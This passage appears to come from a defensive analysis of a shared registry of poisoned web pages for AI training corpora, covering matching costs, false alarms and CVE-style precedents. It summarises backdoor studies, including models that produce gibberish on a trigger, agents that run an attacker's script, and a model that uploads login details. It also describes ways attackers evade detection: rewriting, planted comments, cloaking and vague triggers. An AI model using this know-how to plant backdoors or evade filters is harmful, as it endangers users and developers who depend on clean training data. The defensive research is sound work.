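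They then checked how many of these duplicates standard filters would have removed. MinHash combined with a check for shared 13-word sequences removed 0.09% of the Codeforces duplicates and none of the MBPP ones. All the methods together removed 10.87% and 0.57%, respectively. Olmo's developers had already filtered the data for test questions, so the copies that were easiest to detect had probably been removed before the search began. The duplicates also included more general problems with the same solution, not just paraphrases. Even so, these results suggest that a registry of fingerprints based on wording would miss nearly all poison rewritten with any care.

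Embeddings found the duplicates, but with many false matches. Among the pairs Spiesberger and colleagues sampled, 60% to 85% of those with a cosine similarity above 0.8 were true duplicates, while almost none of the least similar pairs were. They also trained a model on the documents most similar to a set of reasoning puzzles, excluding duplicates. Its score on the puzzles barely changed, so being on the same subject was not enough to raise it. Deleting every page that resembles an entry would therefore lose a lot of data without necessarily removing more poison.

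Rewritten copies may matter more as models improve. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) compared how a document and its translation would each change a model's weights. In weaker models, the changes depended mostly on surface features such as language. In more capable models, the two texts pushed the weights in similar directions. The study didn't test poison or full paraphrases, but its results suggest that a translated poisoned page could affect a large model in almost the same way as the original.

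### Poison inside a longer page

In the examples so far, each poisoned text has been a separate document. An attacker might instead post the text as a comment on someone else's page, a method that researchers have studied. Suppose the 40-word passage appears as a comment under a 2,000-word article. The page's cryptographic hash can't help find the same comment elsewhere. MinHash on whole pages also fails, because only 36 of the page's 2,036 five-word sequences lie within the comment. The page's similarity to the listed passage is therefore 0.018, which makes the chance of a match effectively zero.

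The registry therefore has to list the passage, and developers have to search for passages inside their documents. Some already do this to remove repeated text. *MAP-Neo* (2024), a report on an open bilingual model, describes hashing every run of 50 characters in a text, moving forward one character at a time. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) uses a sorted index of the whole corpus to find repeated strings. Both methods find exact copies of a passage wherever it appears, but a changed word interrupts the match.

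Near-duplicate matching can tolerate small changes, but fewer of them in short passages, as the turnip example showed. The sample registry entry in the last section contains a fingerprint of the 80 words around the trigger. With FineWeb's settings, a passage of that length would have a 99.8% chance of matching after one changed word and an 83% chance after two.

A developer also has to decide where each passage starts and ends. A 1,000-word page contains 500,500 possible passages, far too many to fingerprint separately. Neighbouring passages usually have the same lowest hash number, so Zhang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Duplicate Text Alignment under Weighted Jaccard Similarity*, group them and store the number once per group. In their tests with 64 hash functions, a text of 1,000 tokens needed about 64,000 groups. The number of groups grew in proportion to the length of the text,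 whereas the number of possible passages grows with its square. The method can also give rare words such as "marmalade" more weight than common ones such as "the".

This is thorough but takes a lot of computation. A simpler approach is to cut each document into overlapping passages of 50 words, starting a new one every 25 words. The table estimates the resources this would need for 10 billion documents averaging 500 words, or about 30 terabytes of text. *Olmo 3* reports a final pool of 9.7 billion documents, so 10 billion is realistic.

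| | Whole documents | Overlapping passages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Items to fingerprint | 10 billion | 200 billion |
| MinHash signatures of 112 numbers | 4.5 terabytes | 90 terabytes |
| Embeddings of 768 numbers | 15 terabytes | 307 terabytes |
| Computing the embeddings | 44,000 GPU hours, $110,000 | 89,000 GPU hours, $220,000 |

The computing estimates scale up from the work of Spiesberger and colleagues, who used a model with 8 billion parameters to embed 260 gigabytes of text in about two days on eight H100 graphics processors. The assumed price is $2.50 per processor hour. Kazdan and colleagues embedded about 190 million documents with a 300-million-parameter model. If the cost falls in proportion to the number of parameters, embedding all the passages with the smaller model would cost less than $10,000.

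A large developer could afford any of these options. Penedo and colleagues estimate that they used 80,000 H100 hours just to test their design choices for FineWeb on small models. A university group building its own dataset would struggle to pay $220,000 and would probably have to use exact hashes, MinHash or the smaller embedding model.

B could compute each fingerprint, compare it with the registry and discard it, but it would then have to scan the whole corpus again whenever the registry added entries. Checking new entries takes much less computation if B stores the fingerprints or builds a searchable index. Yoneda and colleagues' index for 1.4 trillion tokens took up 21.6 terabytes compressed. At the same rate, an index of B's 5 trillion words would need nearly 80 terabytes, and B could use it to look up a new phrase in well under a second.

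### Ten million false alarms

Even a matcher with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag 10 million documents out of 10 billion. If B's corpus contained all 1,000 turnip pages and the matcher caught every one, it would still flag 10,000 harmless pages for each poisoned one.

B could delete them all and lose only 0.1% of its data, but a platform that reported users to the police could not accept that many errors. As with Amazon's reports to NCMEC, a threshold that works for deleting pages can produce too many errors when used to add new entries to the registry.

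Krishna and colleagues set their search threshold to flag 1% of human-written texts. At that rate, a corpus of 10 billion documents would produce 100 million false alarms. The real number could be lower, because the human-written texts in their main tests were responses to the same prompts as the stored texts, while most web pages are unrelated to any registry entry.

False alarms also increase as the registry grows, unless its entries are exact hashes. Suppose each entry wrongly matches one harmless page in a million. If the errors are independent, 1,000 entries would flag about 0.1% of harmless pages, and 100,000 would flag about 9.5%. The registry's maintainers would have to tighten the matching thresholds as it grew, or remove entries that no longer found poisoned text.

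Having a language model judge the flagged pages would remove most of the false alarms. Spiesberger and colleagues' judge wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the pairs they had labelled as not duplicates. At that rate, no more than 550,000 of the 10 million false alarms would remain. If each judgement used 2,000 tokens at an assumed price of $0.10 per million, checking all 10 million pages would cost about $2,000. The judge also missed 16.5% and 30.4% of certain harder duplicates, so some poison would stay in the corpus.

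B should test its threshold on as much of the corpus as possible. Kazdan and colleagues found that as they added documents, the average document's closest neighbour became more similar to it, and that beyond about 10 million documents this similarity rose much faster than expected from smaller samples. A threshold that flags no harmless pages in a sample of one million could therefore flag many in the full corpus.

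An average loss of 0.1% would also be spread unevenly across subjects, because false alarms are concentrated among pages that resemble the entries. If a corpus contained 50 million pages on gardening and all 10 million false alarms were among them, it would lose 20% of its gardening pages and nothing else. In practice, the losses would more likely fall on the subjects that attackers choose, such as medicine, elections or computer security, where a developer particularly wants good data.

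Different subjects also need different thresholds. Yang and colleagues found that algebra questions tend to be much more similar to one another than sociology questions are. A threshold of 0.8 could work for algebra but would miss rephrased sociology questions, and a threshold of 0.4 would wrongly flag many algebra questions. MinHash has a similar problem with pages written to a template, such as product listings or legal notices. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* notes that MinHash is excellent at finding licences that differ only in the names they contain. If an attacker poisoned one such page and the registry listed the whole page, every harmless page that uses the same template could match it.

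Smaller languages have less data to spare. Losing ten million pages of 500 words would remove roughly 6.5 billion tokens, which hardly matters in an English corpus of many trillions. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a collection of European Portuguese web text, contains 41 billion tokens, so the same loss would remove about a sixth of it. Embedding models may also be worse at telling texts apart in languages that were rare in their training data. A registry should measure false alarms separately for each major subject and language, and set its thresholds so that none loses more than an agreed share of its text.

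### What duplicate removal already does

Near-duplicate matching may seem redundant, because duplicate removal leaves few near-copies to match against a registry entry. FineWeb's software groups similar pages into clusters and keeps one random page from each. *Olmo 3* reports that MinHash removed 24% of the documents left after exact matching.

However, duplicate removal can leave many copies in a dataset. Penedo and colleagues ran it separately on each of their 96 crawls, so a page that stayed online for years could appear dozens of times. When they tried removing duplicates across all the crawls at once, they lost up to 90% of the text in the oldest crawls, and what remained was worse than what they had removed. Olmo 3's developers divided their documents into 32 parts and ran MinHash on each part separately, which can leave up to 32 near-copies of a document. A registry check can cover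 the whole corpus without losing so much good text, because it removes only pages that resemble an entry.

Some developers also restore part of the repetition. The software behind *Fine PT-PT Web* gives a page more weight if it came from a larger cluster, with a cap for very large clusters that are probably spam or boilerplate. If a developer uses these weights in training, a poisoned page with 50 near-copies could count for more than a page that appeared once.

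The registry helps more when several developers use it. Suppose a poisoned page exists in 20 slightly different copies. Developer A removes duplicates, keeps one copy at random and reports it. Developer B has probably kept a different copy, so an exact hash of A's copy would usually fail to match it, but a near-duplicate fingerprint could still match. B's own duplicate removal can't catch the page, because it only reduces the 20 copies to one and doesn't detect that the remaining copy is poisoned.

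Near-duplicate matching also helps catch poisoned pages that reappear later. When B deletes a poisoned page, its duplicate-removal software has nothing left to compare with the next copy. If the attacker reposts the page a year later with a few words changed, the software would treat it as new text, but a registry entry would still match it.

Developers should delete only pages that match a registry entry directly. FineWeb's duplicate-removal software puts two pages in the same cluster if both match a third, even if they don't match each other. This does little harm when the aim is to keep one page from each cluster. If a registry used the same rule, though, a chain of partial matches could lead from a poisoned page to a harmless one with very different wording.

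## Poison that is rewritten for every document

All the matchers in the last section compare a new text with known poisoned text. An attacker can use a language model to write every poisoned page from scratch, so that no two pages are similar enough to match. Each page is a regenerated document, which has the same poisoning effect as a known text but different wording. Malware authors defeat file hashes in much the same way.

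The attacker can't change everything, though. Training on one document changes a model's weights very slightly. For 1,000 documents to create a backdoor, those small changes must add up, so the documents need something in common that the model can learn. The turnip pages all link "marmalade lighthouse" with praise of turnips. If the attacker put a different random phrase on every page, the model would learn no trigger. A registry can therefore still find rewritten pages if somebody works out what they have in common and can search for it.

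### The 250-document experiment

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of how much poison an attacker needs, and its poisoned documents differ from one another. The researchers trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used more text for larger models, and the largest used over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions. They trained 72 models in all, three for each combination of settings.

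Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to write gibberish whenever a prompt contained the trigger. They measured how much adding the trigger to a prompt raised the output's perplexity, the usual measure of unpredictability, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

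With 250 documents, the increase was above 200 for models of every size, but with 100, no attack succeeded. In the largest model's corpus, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the tokens, so the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents, not their share of the tokens. The researchers found the same pattern when they taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German and when they fine-tuned a finished model. In the fine-tuning tests, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

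Every poisoned document had its own opening and its own gibberish, and they had only one word in common. An exact hash of one document would have matched none of the others, and a near-duplicate search would have missed them too. A search for the shared word would have found all 250. Real attackers would probably avoid gibberish, which ordinary quality filters can detect, but they could vary fluent pages just as thoroughly.

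### How much poison a registry has to catch

Suppose a corpus contains N poisoned documents, and the attack fails if no more than k of them remain. A filter with recall R leaves N × (1 − R) documents. To stop the attack, it therefore needs a recall of at least:

R ≥ 1 − k/N

The table shows the result for k = 100, the number that failed in the experiment, and for k = 750, which could be closer to the limit for a more complicated behaviour.

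| Poisoned documents in the corpus | Recall needed if k = 100 | Recall needed if k = 750 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 250 | 60% | None |
| 1,000 | 90% | 25% |
| 2,500 | 96% | 70% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 92.5% |

Developer B has all 1,000 turnip pages, so it would have to remove 900. Removing the pages A listed would leave 700, and even removing every page found by any of the three developers would leave about 343.

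The true value of k could also be lower than 100. According to Anthropic's account of the study, the backdoor began to appear in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models after they had trained on about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, so a k of 100 leaves very little margin. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for it to do so more than 80% of the time. Document length may matter too. Anthropic points out that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page bigger.

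The same formula gives the number of documents an attacker has to get into the corpus. If 250 must survive and the attacker expects a recall of R, that number is 250/(1 − R). It is 357 at 30% recall, which is 107 more than without the registry, 2,500 at 90%, and 25,000 at 99%. A registry with low recall barely slows an attack, and fingerprints based on wording can't raise recall much when every page is different.

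### Harder behaviours and backdoors that fade

Writing gibberish is one of the simplest things a backdoor can do. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model to upload the user's login details whenever the system date was in 2026, while still doing the task the user had asked for. In 161 training runs, the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and it became common from about 1,000. The model was fine-tuned on example conversations, so the number may not apply to web pages, but the result suggests that k depends heavily on what the attacker wants the model to do.

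Later training can also weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues continued training their German-switching models on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, and the backdoor slowly faded. They then trained the 6.9-billion-parameter model on German questions with English answers, which cut the attack's success rate to almost zero. That was an easy test for the defence because the new examples contradicted the backdoor, and a developer who has never heard of the turnip pages has no reason to write such examples.

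More recent results on ordinary clean training are mixed. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that a round of clean preference training, in which a model learns to favour better answers, switched off a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that a backdoor from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, survived very similar treatment. They trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then used three stages of clean training to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor made an agent download and run a script from the attacker's website.

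For the largest model, the attack worked on 92.0% of test prompts after the first clean stage and 92.7% after the last. For the smallest model, which had 0.6 billion parameters, the final rate was only 13.1%. The researchers counted a prompt as a success if the model gave the malicious command in at least one of 32 tries. This measure favors the attack, although a real attacker would also get many tries.

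Some attacks on the largest model still worked when 0.0005% of the training data was poisoned, or about 500,000 tokens. This is close to the 420,000 tokens in the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* describes an earlier study in which poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data had lasting effects for three of four types of attack. A developer who relied on later training to remove poison that the registry missed would be taking a considerable risk.

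### Poison planted in web comments

Most text on the web never gets into a training corpus, so attackers lose many documents before any registry check. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a comment planted on someone else's website would get into a corpus. They used pages from Common Crawl, not live sites, replacing existing comments with their own short texts and running the pages through the filters used for Dolma 3, the dataset behind Olmo 3.

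| Stage | Share that gets through |
| --- | --- |
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| The planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% |
| The page passes rule-based filters | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All stages together | 0.13% |

The paper's introduction gives the total as 0.15%, but multiplying the rates for each stage gives 0.13%. Even at the lower rate, more documents would be affected than there are in all of Wikipedia, which makes up 0.067% of Dolma 3. The filters judge whole pages, so a good article can help a planted comment below it pass.

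The estimate could be too high, because it counts every page that has comments. The paper's survey of comment systems found that at most 23% of such pages let people post without an account, and moderators would delete some of the posts. The estimate could also be too low, because it is an average over randomly sampled pages and an attacker would choose pages more carefully. Other developers' filters may be stricter or looser than Dolma's.

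At a success rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into a corpus. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated commenting. But their comments averaged 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens, while the poisoned documents in the 250-document experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. It is far from clear that 250 short comments would have the same effect.

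Graf and colleagues also tested how such comments affect a model. They wrote short texts that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus, and trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on them. They then checked how often each model preferred the favoured company when answering new questions. The table shows the increase in this preference over a clean model, in percentage points, before and after instruction tuning, which used clean data to teach the models to answer requests.

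| Model size | 0.001% poison, before | 0.001% poison, after | 0.1% poison, before | 0.1% poison, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 65 million | +3.0 | +1.8 | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +4.2 | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +2.3 | +19.0 | +2.6 |

The poison clearly changed the models, but instruction tuning removed most of the effect in the largest one. The tests used 20 questions for each of three pairs of companies, so an increase of 2.6 points is one or two answers out of 60. When the researchers dropped the question-and-answer labels to make the comments look more natural, the effect on the largest model disappeared after tuning.

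The amount of poison was also large for a commenting campaign. The 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so even poisoning 0.001% of them took about 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments. At a success rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 8 million pages to get that many comments into a corpus.

The results differ sharply from those of Hu and colleagues, whose backdoor survived clean training and worked better in larger models. The type of poison may explain the difference. Instruction tuning changes how a model answers ordinary questions, including questions about which company is better. The tuning data probably contains nothing like a rare trigger, so tuning may not change how the model responds to one.

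### When developers rewrite the text themselves

Some developers have a language model rephrase web pages into cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested whether poison survives this. They took pages with planted comments that had passed every filter, then used GPT-4o mini to paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

About two-thirds of the planted claims (65.3%) survived. Trigger strings survived in only 6.7% of the documents that contained them, and gibberish in 1.2%. If the same rates held for a backdoor like the one in the 250-document experiment, rephrasing would leave about 17 of 250 triggers, far below k. The trigger in the test was a meaningless string of four letters, which a paraphrasing model is likely to drop. Graf and colleagues report that the other triggers they tried survived no more often, but a phrase that fits naturally into its sentence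 might.

Rephrasing also makes a registry harder to use. When B's software rewrites a page that contains a false claim, the claim usually survives in wording that no fingerprint of the original will match. B has created a regenerated document without the attacker's help. Developers should therefore check their data against the registry before they rephrase it, and record which original page each new text came from.

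### Searching for a fixed phrase

B can use an entry that lists "marmalade lighthouse" to find the 700 pages that A never saw, however the attacker worded the rest of each page. If the attacker misspelled the phrase on some pages, B may miss those, but it can miss up to 100 pages and still reach the 90% recall it needs.

Hu and colleagues showed how much an attacker can vary the text around a trigger. They had a language model write poisoned documents on 10,000 technical topics in up to 50 styles, including forum answers, changelogs and manual pages. This allows up to 500,000 combinations of topic and style, so a fingerprint of one document would be almost useless for finding another. In one version, though, every document contained the same row of ten rare punctuation marks, which a simple search would find with almost no false alarms.

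In another version the trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", as if the attacker were targeting that company's computers. This trigger was much more effective, and it worked even with paths that had never appeared in the poisoned data, so a list of the exact paths would have been incomplete. A registry entry could instead describe the pattern, but many legitimate technical documents also contain file paths with a company's name.

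Searching for the attacker's web address solves much of this problem. Every document had to contain the address as well as the trigger, so that the model would learn where to find the script it was meant to run. A search for pages with both would flag very few harmless ones. The attacker can change the script at that address, but can't change the address without teaching the model a new one. A registry entry should record such fixed parts of the behaviour alongside the trigger.

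The attacker could also use several triggers, so that finding one doesn't expose the rest. Dividing the 1,000 turnip pages equally among ten unrelated phrases would leave only 100 pages for each, which may be too few. Giving each phrase 250 pages would take 2,500 pages in total. Using many triggers therefore requires more poisoned pages, unless the phrases are similar enough for the model to learn them as one.

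### Triggers made of a topic or a style

Souly and colleagues cite earlier research in which triggers were based on sentence structure, writing style, punctuation or references to recent events, rather than on a particular phrase. An attacker could, for example, teach a model to praise turnips whenever a user mentions a rainy weekend, in whatever words. The poisoned pages might mention a wet Saturday, a cancelled picnic or two days of drizzle, so no single search phrase would find them all.

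A registry entry for such a trigger would have to describe the topic and include examples, so that other developers could build a classifier or have a language model judge each page. Suppose B's corpus has 2 million pages about rainy weekends, of which 1,000 are poisoned. Having a language model judge them all would cost about $400, at the price and page length assumed in the last section. Deleting all 2 million would remove only 0.02% of a 10-billion-document corpus, but B's model would learn less about an ordinary subject.

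The judge would also have to be unusually good. If it missed poisoned pages as often as the judge in the last section missed harder duplicates, between 165 and 304 of them would remain, but B needs to get down to 100. The judge's job would be easier if it looked for pages that combine rainy weekends with praise of turnips, since honest writers have little reason to connect the two.

Vague triggers have disadvantages for attackers too. Many ordinary users talk about rainy weekends, so somebody would probably notice the turnips soon after release. A model may also learn the behaviour without learning when to use it. Pallakonda and colleagues saw this when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones in their fine-tuning data. Most of those models uploaded login details on more than 2% of requests that didn't contain the trigger. The attacker has to choose between a precise trigger, which a registry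 can search for, and a vague one, which users are more likely to set off by accident.

### Poison with nothing to search for

Some poison has no phrase, topic or style that a reader could identify. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes poison that none of 11 data-level filters could reliably remove, although one filter stopped it for one of four targets. If an attacker could plant such poison in web pages, a registry could usefully list only the individual pages that somebody had already traced.

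There are good reasons to doubt this would work on the web. Draganov and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, in which a finished model learns from example answers, and in most of their tests every example was poisoned. The attack's strength also depended on the share of poisoned examples, not just their number. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 had about the same effect as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. An attacker would have to plant 4 billion documents to reach the same 40% share of a web corpus with 10 billion.

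A more realistic danger is a ready-made fine-tuning dataset that a developer downloads from a stranger. A registry could help here by listing the whole dataset, with its publisher and file hashes, without having to identify individual examples. Developers would lose little by avoiding it. But someone would still have to discover that models trained on the dataset behave oddly, and the attacker could republish it under another name. Draganov and colleagues recommend tracking where data comes from and auditing models after training.

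The attack in *Winter Soldier*, the 2025 study in which Bouaziz and colleagues taught models secret responses with a tiny share of poisoned text, has nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. The researchers chose the poisoned text to maximise:

cos(∇L(secret), ∇L(poison))

This is the cosine similarity between the change to the model's weights that training on the secret would cause and the change that training on the poison does cause. The poisoned texts therefore pushed the weights in a common direction. A registry could in theory describe that direction, but checking a corpus for it would mean calculating every document's effect on a particular model, which would take far more computation than a text search.

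Bouaziz and colleagues' method produced garbled strings of words, and an off-the-shelf quality classifier rated every one as low quality. Many developers already use such classifiers, which would probably remove this poison before a registry was needed. The attack also required knowledge of the target model's design and of how it divides text into tokens. The researchers tested models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and warn that further work could make the poison harder to spot.

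Neither study shows that an attacker could both hide poison in fluent text and make it work when it makes up only a tiny share of a web corpus. If an attacker managed both, searching for known features of the poison would fail, and a registry would be of little use except for finding exact copies and known sources.

### Sites that serve different text to different crawlers

The examples so far assume that A, B and C all received the same pages. But a website's server can identify which crawler is requesting a page, so an attacker who owns the site could send each company's crawler a different version and show human visitors an ordinary gardening page.

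Suppose the turnip site sends A's crawler pages with "marmalade lighthouse" and B's crawler pages with a different phrase. A's entry would be useless for searching B's corpus, even though both companies crawled the same addresses. The attacker would need no extra websites, since each of the 1,000 addresses can supply a poisoned page to every company. But splitting the pages among several triggers would leave fewer for each one.

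The method works only on sites the attacker controls, because somebody who posts a comment on another person's blog can't decide which visitors see it. It also can't send different versions to developers who get their text from the same archive. If A and B both use Common Crawl, they have the same copy whatever the site sends to other crawlers. A developer can also visit a sample of pages without identifying itself as a crawler and compare them with what its crawler received.

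A registry could make these comparisons much easier. If A's entry includes the page's address, B can look up its own copy even when the text doesn't match. A difference alone proves little, since unpoisoned pages often change too, but if B's copy repeatedly links some other odd phrase with turnips, B has found its own version of the attack. Graf and colleagues suggest a related check, which is to compare snapshots of a page from successive crawls and treat new user-submitted text as riskier. A registry whose members crawl separately could compare their copies from the same week.

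Entries based on addresses also need care, because the site might have sent poison only to A. B's copy would then be harmless, and B would gain nothing by deleting it. The registry should record which crawler collected the page and when, so that B knows whether to expect the same text.

### The cost of rewriting and the cost of discovery

Rewriting is very cheap. If each of the 1,000 turnip pages has about 750 words, a language model has to write roughly a million tokens, which would cost $10 at an assumed price of $10 per million. Discovering the poison costs much more, say $15,000 for a month of work by A's staff. If their entries contain only fingerprints of the 300 pages they found, the attacker can write replacements for $3, and no registry could keep up at those relative costs.

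If the registry lists the trigger, the same $15,000 is enough to expose all 1,000 pages in every archive that holds them. Rewording the pages no longer helps the attacker, who needs a new trigger phrase and enough new pages that get through the filters. Writing those pages is the cheapest part of that work. Discussing the 250-document result, Anthropic similarly argues that attackers were already limited mainly by the difficulty of getting their text into a training dataset.

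Anthropic also calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker has to choose the poisoned text first and the defender can inspect it afterwards. This advantage applies to a registry only if someone discovers the trigger before other developers train on the pages.

Suppose an attacker starts a new campaign every three months, each with a new trigger and 1,000 new pages, and defenders take a year to discover each trigger. A developer that trains on five years of crawls has pages from 20 campaigns, 16 of which are in the registry. Searching for the 16 listed triggers removes 16,000 of the 20,000 poisoned pages, a recall of 80%. But recall is zero for each of the four most recent campaigns, so all 1,000 pages from each remain and all four backdoors could work. A registry therefore has to calculate recall for each backdoor separately, because reporting only the average would make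 its members look much safer than they are.

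## Removing known poison and tracing the models exposed to it

A developer that finds a poisoned page before training can delete it, but one that has already trained on the page has to work out which models learned from it and what to do about them. Lists of abuse images and malware help little with this, because a match shows only that a file is bad. The closest precedent is the vulnerability database, a public record of flaws in legitimate software.

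### From a reported flaw to a repair

A vulnerability record describes a flaw in a product that people want to keep, whereas a blocklist entry identifies something nobody should have. The record lists the affected versions and usually points to a fix. For example, Heartbleed (CVE-2014-0160) affected versions 1.0.1 to 1.0.1f of the encryption library OpenSSL, and version 1.0.1g fixed it. A company that knew which version it was running could tell at once whether it had to update.

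CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a programme that MITRE runs for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Someone who finds a flaw reports it to the product's maker or to another organisation that the programme has authorised to assign CVE numbers, and that organisation publishes a short record. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the standards agency NIST runs, copies the record within about an hour. NIST's contractors then add a severity score, the type of flaw, references and a machine-readable list of affected products. Companies' security software compares that list with what they have installed.

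The analysts spend most of their time listing the affected products, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026). Even large software firms struggle with the required format, so the analysts often redo the firms' lists. For a poisoned page, the equivalent would be a list of every crawl and dataset that contains it. Software could compile much of this list by looking up the page's address in the indexes of public crawls.

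Severity scores proved subjective. The Inspector General had two specialists score each of 69 flaws, and they agreed on only eight. A poison registry would do better to report how often the trigger works than to invent a score.

### The backlog at the National Vulnerability Database

NIST mostly kept up with new records until February 2024, when its contract for the analysts lapsed. CISA had provided nearly $3.8 million in the 2023 fiscal year, about half the database's funding, and did not renew its contribution. A new contract followed in May, but the new team wasn't fully trained until November.

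NIST promised to clear the backlog, then about 13,000 records, by the end of September 2024. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General calculated that NIST would have had to process about 6,200 records a month to do so, but it has never processed more than 5,000 in a month. By the end of 2025 the backlog had passed 27,000.

CISA had started adding similar details to CVE records in May 2024, but NIST didn't use them until March 2025, when its system could first show who had supplied each piece of information. The two agencies duplicated at least 21,000 pieces of work. A poison registry should record the source of every field from the start, so it can use a member's test results without presenting them as its own.

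In April 2026, NIST stopped trying to analyse every record (NIST, 2026). It had processed nearly 42,000 in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025. It now gives priority to flaws that attackers are known to have used, flaws in software used by the federal government, and flaws in software officially classed as critical (Jha, 2026, *NIST Just Changed How It Tracks and Prioritizes CVEs*). NIST moved the backlog of records published before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled".

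The number of new CVE records has kept rising. More than 67,000 had been published in 2026 by 18 September, and the forecast for the end of December was 96,000 (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). The total had already passed 100,000 by mid-November (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*). In August, NIST asked the public how it could use more automation and AI (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). In September, CISA published a framework for better records, but the framework set no targets or deadlines.

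The CVE programme was nearly interrupted in April 2025, when CISA's $57.8 million contract with MITRE reached its expiry date. CISA then extended the contract for 11 months (The Record, 2025). Hartman, a senior CISA official, called this a contract administration problem and denied that money was short. In January 2026, CISA's partners on the programme's board were told that there would be "no funding cliff in March" (CSO, 2026). Members of Congress have since considered writing CISA's role into law, but officials have warned that rigid rules could stop the programme from adapting (DiMolfetta, 2026).

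Poison entries need at least as much analysis as CVE records, so a registry could easily develop the same kind of backlog. If A submitted hashes of 300 pages and nobody worked out the trigger, B and C could delete those pages but would have no trigger to search for. The registry could start with groups of pages that appear in widely used crawls and have a confirmed trigger, since those entries would protect the most models.

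Registries can also record the wrong dates. MITRE acknowledged that 87% of its recent CVE records had inaccurate publication times (Gooding, 2026, *MITRE Acknowledges Inaccurate Publication Timestamps in 87% of Its Recent CVE Records*). A wrong date in a poison entry could lead a developer to check the wrong crawl, where the page might be harmless or missing.

### Lists of malicious software packages

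Programmers usually download some of their code ready-made, in packages from public sites such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Attackers upload packages that steal passwords or other files, often under a name that resembles a popular one. Updating does not help someone who has installed such a package, because the whole package is malicious.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, keeps a public collection of reports on these packages. Brown and Harush Kadouri (2023) counted over 15,000 when it launched. The reports use the Open Source Vulnerability (OSV) format, designed for ordinary software flaws, so existing security tools can read them.

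OSV's *Malicious code in scraper-npm (PyPI)* (2026) is a typical entry. It lists the package's name, the site that hosted it, the one affected version, 1.0.4, and a web domain connected with the attack. It describes the package as stealing files and giving the attacker continuing access to the computer. The entry's two cryptographic hashes seem to identify the analyst's reports rather than the package, but the name and version are enough to find the package. The collection imported the first report about 24 minutes after the analyst published it.

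An entry for a malicious software package can cover specific versions or all of them. *Detecting Malicious Packages using the OSV API* (Douglas, 2026) describes a single entry for two hijacked versions of Axios, a popular and otherwise legitimate package. Another entry covers every version of "reuests", a fake of the Python package "requests". A registry of poisoned training data should allow both kinds of entry. If an attacker changed a respected gardening site for one month, the registry should list only that month's copies, but it could list an attacker's own site in full.

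The collection has grown very quickly. Twinkle (2026), an AI agent that publishes on a security researcher's blog, counted about 226,000 malicious-package records for npm and PyPI in May 2026, though the figure is rough because it came from a keyword search. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says its researchers had identified 188,550 malicious packages by then, all but 12 of them on npm, and that it publishes its findings to the collection, so AWS may account for most of the list. By November the newest entry in OSV's *Vulnerability Database* was number 18,757 for the year.

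Four entries from a single day in that database are named qzc690382, qzc690383, qzc690384 and qzc690385. Someone had apparently uploaded a series of packages with numbered names, and each needed its own entry. Such an attacker can evade a list of exact names by changing the name, just as rewriting a page can evade a list of exact hashes. Twinkle argues that a few recurring methods cover the whole collection and that scanners should look for those instead. But its groups contain only about 1,200 of the 214,000 npm records, so its count doesn't show that a few methods cover the whole collection.

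Once a package is listed, the site that hosts it normally takes it down. Programmers who already have it find out from a scanner, which compares the names and versions of the packages in their project with the collection. A scanner can also block a change that would add a listed package. OSV marks these entries "No fix available", and the programmer has to remove the package. Removing it does not recover stolen passwords or necessarily shut the attacker out. Similarly, deleting a poisoned page does not change a model that has already learned from it.

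Douglas recommends waiting at least three days before installing an update, because most malicious packages have an entry by then. AI developers could also delay using new crawls, but they might have to wait more than a year, since the turnip pages went online 15 months before A listed them.

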